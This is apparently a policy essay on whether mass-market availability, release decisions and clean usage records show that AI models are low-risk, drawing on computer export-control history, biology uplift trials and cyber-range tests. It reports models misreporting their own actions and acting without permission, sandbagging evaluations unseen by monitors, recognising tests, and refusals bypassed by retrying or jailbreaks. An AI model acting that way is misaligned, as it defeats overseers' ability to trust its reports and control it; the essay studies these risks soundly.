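The government repeatedly relied on the futility argument for computers, and auditors kept checking it. The United States controlled computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Most exports below a set limit needed no licence, and in January 1996 the government raised that limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. It also sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. In August 2000 the president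 set the limit for computers going to countries like China and Russia at 28,000 MTOPS, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By January 2002 it was 190,000, almost seven times as high.

The 1996 decision rested on a Stanford University study which concluded that the computers were uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and governments lacked the resources to control them. GAO (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. The study's principal author told the auditors that the government's data were inadequate for such an assessment, and the study had recommended collecting better data. Except for nuclear weapons, the government still hadn't determined which military tasks particular countries could do with faster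 computers, or how fast the computers would have to be.

After the 1996 change, exporters sent unlicensed high-performance computers to China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The shipment to the laboratory is evidence against the claim that such computers were easy to get everywhere, because a laboratory that could buy them legally from another seller would have had less reason to get them illegally. Supporters of looser limits could also cite the shipment as proof that controls can be evaded.

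Congress responded in 1997 by requiring the executive branch to justify each new limit. According to GAO, the justification had to address whether other countries could supply the faster computers, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect US security. Showing that the computers were available abroad doesn't answer the questions about military uses and security. S. 149 would have repealed the law's provisions on computer performance.

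In 2000, GAO reported that the executive branch had raised the limits because it believed the machines had become uncontrollable, but had not clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. The justification for the 2002 increase assumed that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available. GAO surveyed ten companies, found only one that had such a machine, and called the decision "analytically weak", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government still wasn't fully meeting the law's requirements.

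GAO showed that officials gave "uncontrollable" as a reason without establishing that the computers were, and then mostly did not examine the question of harm. It did not show that the old limits would have worked. Computers were getting faster so quickly that a premature forecast of wide availability could soon come true.

### A games console and a graphics card

In April 2000 Japan briefly controlled exports of a mass-market product, Sony's PlayStation 2, which had sold 1.4 million units in Japan since March. The Trade Ministry required special permits to export the console because parts of it processed images fast enough to resemble a missile guidance system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The requirement applied to exports worth more than $472 and the console cost $376, so a traveller could take one abroad without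 a permit but not two. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. Sony's spokesman said that competitors were catching up and that the rules would eventually need another look, which is a version of the foreign-availability argument.

The games journalist Quang Hong reported that the ministry soon simplified the procedure, after reclassifying the console as a general-purpose product. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya: "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." This reason concerns what the console was for and who normally bought it, and doesn't settle whether its chips could guide a missile. The original fear may well have been exaggerated, but reclassifying the console didn't change its hardware.

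Gaming hardware has become a more serious matter because the graphics cards that draw scenes in games can also train and run AI models. Since October 2023, US rules have scored chips by "total processing performance", roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled even if it was designed for gamers. Some slower chips are controlled too, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. A gaming card therefore gets lenient treatment as a consumer product only if it scores below 4,800.

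Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, scores about 5,300, just over the limit. The 2023 rule allowed exports of such cards to China under a licence exception if the exporter notified BIS first. Nvidia soon brought out a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

The same scores give a rough estimate of the computing power somebody could gather from gaming cards. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip of the same generation, scores about 15,800, three times as much as the 4090, so on paper 30,000 4090s match 10,000 H100s. In practice the 4090s would do worse at training a large model, because each has 24 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. They also lack the H100's fast direct links, so they would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. They do better on work that splits into separate pieces, such as running many copies of a small model.

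A warehouse full of graphics cards might be a threat even though a single card is not. The mass-market tests for software and encryption depend on whether a shop will sell to anyone, not on how much one buyer has collected. Japan's $472 threshold was clumsy, but it did distinguish between one console and a lorryload. Quantity also affects how easily sales can be controlled, because a government is much more likely to notice an order for 30,000 cards than an order for one.

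### Two separate properties

How well an item can be controlled depends on how many people can supply it, how easily it travels and whether anyone can copy it, while how hazardous it is depends on what it can do. Hazardous items can be easy or hard to control, and so can harmless ones.

| | Easy to control | Hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low hazard** | A church organ, which few workshops can build and nobody can smuggle in a suitcase | A crossword app that anyone can download |
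| **High hazard** | Highly enriched uranium, which few countries can produce and which governments guard | The source code of Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras and routers to attack websites, which its author posted online in 2016 |

An exemption based on futility covers both Mirai and the crossword app because export officials can't do much about either, even though the risks are very different. Dangerous items that anyone can get are among the riskiest, and they are the ones this kind of exemption is most likely to release from control.

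An item can also become harder to control without becoming safer. Between 1996 and 2011, encryption programs spread so widely that BIS saw no use in regulating many of them. Over the same period, consumers gained access to much stronger encryption, which made the programs more useful to everyone, including the criminals and foreign governments that had worried officials.

Mass-market availability and low risk are probably correlated in practice. Governments guard enriched uranium because it is dangerous, and most companies would rather not sell a weapon to the public. But the correlation exists because people noticed hazards and acted on them, so it is weakest for new products whose hazards nobody has looked for.

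### The case for exempting what nobody can contain

The exemptions can be good policy even for hazardous products. Suppose an American company sells a $50 program, and a hostile army could buy an equivalent from a shop in another country. If the company needs a licence, it waits, pays a lawyer and loses some customers, while the army buys the foreign program and is as dangerous as before. John Douglass of the Aerospace Industries Association told the Senate Banking Committee that moving the source of supply punishes the exporter, not the importer. Reviewing the program would also take an afternoon that a licensing officer could have spent on an application to export parts for a uranium centrifuge.

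Honest buyers also lose, because some of the company's foreign customers would have used the program to protect medical records or bank accounts and may now settle for something worse. A control that stops no adversary therefore does harm without improving security, and it may lead the public to believe wrongly that somebody has dealt with the danger.

This argument is sound when the control would stop nobody, but the computer disputes show how easily officials can assume that without checking. Even if buyers can get around a control, it can be useful by delaying them, raising the price or limiting how much they can get. Cox's shop in Europe would have sold Chinese intelligence a computer, but probably not 5,000 in one afternoon. The control would still impose costs on honest sellers, so somebody would have to decide whether the benefit justified them. That decision depends on how much harm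 the item could do, so officials can ignore hazard only when a control would achieve nothing.

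## What a public release, and years of public use, can show about risk

An official deciding whether to impose a control needs some idea of how much harm the item could do, unless the control would achieve nothing. Testing every product is slow and expensive, so officials may look for evidence that is easier to get. With a public AI model, they already know that the developer chose to release it and that people have used it for some time without a disaster. Both facts can be used as evidence about risk, but the first is only as good as the screening before release, and the second depends on how much the absence of a disaster so far can show.

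### The decision to release

A release is evidence of safety only if developers are less likely to release hazardous products than harmless ones. Suppose developers build 100 AI capabilities, 10 of them hazardous, and screen them all before release. If they pass 81 of the 90 harmless capabilities and stop 9 of the 10 hazardous ones, 82 go on sale, of which one (about 1%) is hazardous. A regulator who knew only that a capability was on sale could reasonably treat it as low hazard.

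If the developers stop only two of the hazardous capabilities, 89 capabilities go on sale and eight of them are hazardous. That is about 9%, only slightly below the 10% the regulator would have assumed without checking whether the capability was on sale.

| Hazardous capabilities stopped | On sale | Hazardous share of those on sale | Held back | Hazardous share of those held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
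| 9 of 10 | 82 | 1% | 18 | 50% |
| 2 of 10 | 89 | 9% | 11 | 18% |
| 1 of 10 | 90 | 10% | 10 | 10% |

In the last row, the developers reject one capability in ten whether or not it is hazardous, so the regulator learns nothing about a capability's risk from its release. An outsider might still see their ten rejections as diligence.

Inferring low risk from availability works fairly well for medicines sold without a prescription. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter has to show the Food and Drug Administration that ordinary people can use it safely without a doctor. A shopper who assumes the drug is low risk is therefore relying on a review by an agency that doesn't profit from the sale. Over-the-counter drugs can still do harm, though. An overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver, and British shops limit how much of it they sell at once.

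The developer of an AI model mostly decides whether to release it. It chooses the tests and the pass mark, and it loses revenue if the model fails. Outside testers can still make a difference. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how this biosecurity group got access to OpenAI's latest flagship model 22 days before its launch in November. The group switched off one layer of protection, the classifiers, to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Customers were probably never exposed to the problem, because the versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, but without the testing the model might have launched with a weak second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its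 final report four days before the launch, and OpenAI made the decision to launch.

### Models that developers themselves rate as dangerous

The leading companies sort models into tiers by what the models could do, then sell models from the high tiers with stronger safeguards. The example assumes instead that developers screen models to keep hazardous capabilities off the market.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wasn't sure that the model needed these protections, but couldn't rule out that it did. In July, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

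The ratings of models on public sale have since gone up. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. In September 2026, it judged that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

OpenAI has released models from a higher tier of its own scale. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, "Critical" is the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

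- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, but in *Path to Astra* (2026) it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

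Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first Critical model and "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary ChatGPT subscribers would get it "in the coming days". Its successor, GPT-6.2, followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes GPT-6.2's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also rated High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model released outside the company.

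So a developer can screen well and still sell hazardous capabilities. In the example of the 100 capabilities, suppose that the developers catch nine of the ten hazardous ones, build safeguards for seven of those nine, and release the seven. The 89 capabilities on sale then include eight hazardous ones, the same figures as for the developers who caught only two. A regulator looking at the market could not tell the two groups apart, although the first group has safeguards on seven of its eight hazardous products and the second doesn't know that it has any.

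The release of such a model, like that of Fable 5.2, is therefore mainly evidence that the company trusts its safeguards. That trust may be justified. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. The whole product should do much better, because it also has classifiers and account monitoring, and someone who makes 20 such attempts is likely to attract attention.

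In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic says breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes delay a release because of risk. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay lasted about four weeks.

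In September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

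This is some of the best evidence that a developer's decision to release a model is informative about its risk. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. Since this shows that OpenAI does not release everything it builds, a regulator can reasonably put somewhat more weight on its other releases as signs of low risk.

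How much more depends on why OpenAI scrapped the release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, Zeff (2026) gives the reasons offered by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had got worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools that might be unsafe.

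Both faults hurt the customer first. A customer whose assistant falsely claims to have run a test, or sends an email nobody approved, will complain and may cancel the subscription. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. With misuse, the two kinds of reasons conflict, because a criminal who gets help with a break-in has no reason to complain, and the victims are not the seller's customers. I expect a seller's screening to be more reliable for faults that annoy buyers than for abilities that buyers could use against other people.

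However, OpenAI does have some concern for those strangers, since it accepted inconvenience to its subscribers to protect them. It spent weeks strengthening Astra's protections against hacking and warned customers that these would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

Screening may also become harder as models improve. A test before release is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing. The testers had pushed the model to do this, so the result doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted. But it does make a reassuring score weaker evidence than it would be for a drug or a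 car.

### Does a restricted release prove danger?

People also treat the lack of a public release as a sign of high risk. When Anthropic declined to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, many concluded that the model must be dangerous.

Holding a product back is evidence that it is hazardous, but far from proof. In the example, half of the capabilities that good screeners hold back are hazardous, five times the starting share. Even among those that poor screeners hold back, 18% are hazardous. Developers may also restrict a model for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a shortage of computing power, an unfinished product, or a desire for publicity.

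James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that Anthropic was not the first company to use warnings of grave threats as a public relations tool. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted another sceptic, who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate it for themselves. That complaint is fair, because a company that restricts a model also keeps most people from checking its reasons for doing so.

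A few outsiders did have access to Claude Mythos Preview, including the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had claimed a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed an improvement, mainly in simulated multi-stage attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

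Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the fullest review of the public evidence. It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw. The public argument had treated these two skills as one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit capability and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some sceptics had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI found that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

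The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

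Epoch AI concluded that the abilities weren't just hype, and that software makers would have to fix flaws much faster if everybody had these abilities. The people who took the restriction as a sign of danger were therefore right about exploits, though their reasons may have been weaker than they thought.

In June, two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Fable 5 on public sale. Its underlying model, Mythos 5, scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, but Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards. Someone who judged risk by availability alone would have thought the stronger model was the safer one.

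### A record without a catastrophe

Some of the sceptics that Epoch AI answered also argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that its launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This inference is based on the model's record since launch and doesn't depend on trusting the developer.

Lewis made a more general version of this argument after the government lifted its June export controls on Anthropic's models. He wrote for CEPA that effective controls rest on "experience and actual evidence". Missiles and chemical weapons have clearly done harm, and he thought nothing comparable existed for AI. The argument is serious because controls cost honest people money, and an official who needs no evidence of harm could restrict almost anything.

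The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, helps to show how much risk a clean record can rule out. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability in each trial is about 3/*n*.

To derive the rule, let *p* be the probability of the event in one trial. The chance of no events in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

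If a model has been on public sale for 24 months without a catastrophe, and each month counts as a trial, the 95% upper bound on the monthly chance of a catastrophe is 3/24, or 0.125. (Solving the equation exactly gives 0.117.) At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following year would be nearly 80%. Two years without a catastrophe therefore don't rule out a risk that no sensible regulator would accept.

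The figure of 0.125 is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. A clean record fits a risk of zero even better. A regulator may have other grounds for thinking that the true figure is tiny, but that conclusion would then rest mostly on those grounds rather than on the record. The model would have to stay on sale for 300 months, or 25 years, with a clean record before the record alone could bring the bound down to 1% a month.

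### Many users are not many trials

Counting each person's month of use as a separate trial, instead of counting only 24 monthly trials, does not lower the upper bound on next month's risk, because the number of users cancels out. Ten million people over 24 months make 240 million trials, which gives an upper bound of one in 80 million for each. But the same ten million people will use the model next month too, so the upper bound for the whole month is ten million times one in 80 million, or 0.125, the same as with 24 trials.

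Most of those users would never attempt an attack, so their conversations add no evidence about what happens when someone does. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, ten of the ten million would. Suppose each of them tried twice in the two years and failed both times. That makes 20 trials, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% on the chance that an attempt succeeds.

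Even 20 may be too high. The rule assumes independent trials, and attackers copy one another. If all ten people used the same jailbreak and the same safeguard stopped it, their failures are closer to one trial than 20, and a single new jailbreak could let all of them through. An able group may also spend a year preparing before it tries anything. An observer may count a month as clean because no one has found the intruders yet.

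Smaller incidents are more informative. Air-safety investigators study near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly, and AI developers have begun to do something similar. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their instructions as "low rather than very low". It made the change after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not after a catastrophe. OpenAI reports that in one such test, AI agents broke into another company's systems.

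### New models and late discoveries

Few models stay current for 24 months. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had been public for 75 days when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule of three doesn't work for a period that short because it gives a probability above 1. The exact equation gives an upper bound of about 70% a month, so a 75-day record can rule out only very high monthly probabilities.

Experience with an old model can still be evidence about a new one if the two are very similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). But the report also lists two limitations. Relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

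The models that OpenAI built after GPT-6 Astra show that a new model may not resemble its predecessor in ways that matter for risk. GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company never released, was less honest about its actions than the model before it. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks, and before release it adjusted what the model would refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly fixed the problem. A regulator who judged either model by its predecessor's record would have credited it with qualities it had partly lost. The record of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, is also poor evidence about a model rated Critical, because any attacks that only the stronger model makes possible could not have happened yet.

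An old model can become more dangerous too, because people keep finding out what it can do. They connect it to better tools, let it work for longer or learn how to phrase a request. Sometimes a new test reveals an ability the model already had. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a new simulated company network with no deliberately built-in vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, got through it with the model's safeguards switched off. It could presumably have done so on the day of its release, but the test wasn't available then.

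OpenAI similarly cautioned in a September update to GPT-6 Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What mass use is good at finding

Supporters of early release can reply that all of this underrates the public as testers. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 conversations. A laboratory that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If ten million people each have one conversation a day, the mistake will occur about 100 times on the first day.

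The public also tries things that no tester would think of, because a laboratory's staff tend to have similar training and similar ideas about what might go wrong, whereas the public includes teenagers, divorce lawyers and people who mix three languages in one question. The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault for all users as soon as someone reports it. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and has a team working around the clock to deal with new ones. On this view, a restricted model is more worrying because its flaws have yet to be found.

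Public use is better than any laboratory at finding common faults that users notice and want fixed. It is much less reliable for finding deliberate misuse, because somebody who discovers a jailbreak and wants to use it has no reason to report it. Customers also use the product only with its safeguards on, so they can learn about the safeguards but little about the underlying capability. SecureBio and the AI Security Institute could study that capability because the developer let them switch the safeguards off. With an open-weight model, the public may find flaws just as quickly, but the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

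The reply also assumes that people can tolerate the harm that reveals a fault. Somebody can correct a wrong tax calculation, but an epidemic is too harmful a way to discover a fault.

Developers can get some of the benefit of public testing at lower risk by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and even after other customers got the model, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. But the first stage was due to last only days, which is long enough for common faults to appear but probably too short to learn much about what a patient attacker could do.

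## What publicly available models have been shown to do

Researchers can measure how much a public model would help an attacker without waiting for an attack. The usual measure is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with only the internet. A model can answer many questions about viruses correctly and still give little uplift, because its users could have found the same facts elsewhere or can't put them to use.

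The evidence on biology looks quite different from the evidence on hacking. Both go out of date within months, so it matters which model the researchers tested.

### Biology on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Each question requires the candidate to pick out all the true statements from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, the leading model in spring 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of tests on its own model, cautions that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge and not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

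Zhang and colleagues tested what models do for novice users. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

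On the virology test, the novices averaged 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts without models averaged 22.2%. Over all eight sets of tasks, having a model multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, which slightly overstates the gain, because the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

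The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%, so many of the novices were probably asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

In one set of tasks the models made no clear difference. Novices scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the task, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is hard to interpret.

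Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an effect of similar size when it asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that graders used a ten-point scale and that AISI checked the scale by trying out selected instructions in a laboratory.

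Developers also run their own trials. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models with novices and found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which was one reason for the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. A company can reasonably take extra care because of a result from ten people, but one or two unusually able participants could account for most of the measured uplift.

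### Biology in the laboratory

Someone with good instructions for making a virus still has to keep cells alive, avoid contaminating them and measure tiny volumes of liquid. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with this physical work, and is the largest such trial to date.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. For four hours each weekday over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

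The participants had no teacher and, apart from safety training and a short course on using chatbots, had to work everything out for themselves, including which materials to request from a list that contained irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and included o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. None had safety classifiers switched on. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

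Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without them (6.6%). These are too few successes to establish much about the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The models seem to have helped somewhat with the intermediate steps. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

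The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it is probably the best single estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped a beginner in a laboratory.

The trial was too small for such difficult work. Its planners expected 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them. At the completion rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A separate group of biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also too high, especially for novices using a model.

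One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that built the models. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main comparison before participants started work.

### Why the written tests and the laboratory trial disagree

Part of the explanation is that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Someone who has never seen a healthy dish of cells won't easily recognise one from a description. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

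Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often named the wrong pieces of DNA when participants needed specific ones. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the wrong things. An experienced biologist would have caught some of these mistakes.

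Some participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to help.

An invented example shows how a large gain on a written test can be hard to detect in a laboratory trial. Suppose that 50% of novices can write a workable plan on the test without a model and 90% can with one. Only one in ten people with a workable plan has the practical skill to carry it out, and the model doesn't change that. Then 5% of novices succeed in the laboratory without a model and 9% succeed with one. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about four would succeed without the model and seven with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though the model nearly doubles the number of people who can do the work.

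The laboratory trial makes very large effects unlikely for novices using models of that generation, since the pooled estimate has an upper limit of about 2.6 times, but it doesn't show that the written tests were wrong. The trial probably overstates what a beginner could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

Lack of manual skill may become less of an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. One task was to write code for a liquid-handling robot, and a real robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly. Using such a robot takes less dexterity, but a person still needs the money to buy it, the right materials and somewhere to work.

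All the biology results above come from models released in 2025, and the models on sale in December 2026 are more than a year newer. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

### Hacking in simulated networks

Hacking involves much less physical work than biology. Attackers mostly work on computers, where models also operate, so success in a realistic hacking simulation is better evidence of practical ability than success in a written biology test.

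The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, but it wasn't publicly available. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, performed about as well in AISI's tests. Neither model could complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system.

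AISI's newest test is considerably harder. Its network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately built-in vulnerabilities. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, and the research systems were the target. AISI gave each model a goal and a computer connected to the network, but no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

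The attack was also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching it. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services. These are good reasons to doubt that the models could break into a bank with a large security staff, but they are less reassuring for a small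 company that has nobody watching its network outside working hours.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary subscriber would normally get much less.

That last caveat matters much less for open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched a closed model almost seven months older and typically stalled about a third of the way through. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but a full-length run cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models.

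Safeguards did little to hinder the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times, as anyone who downloads these models can do.

Models' hacking abilities have grown quickly. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI wasn't sure whether they marked the start of a faster one. Tests run in the spring are therefore poor evidence about models released that autumn.

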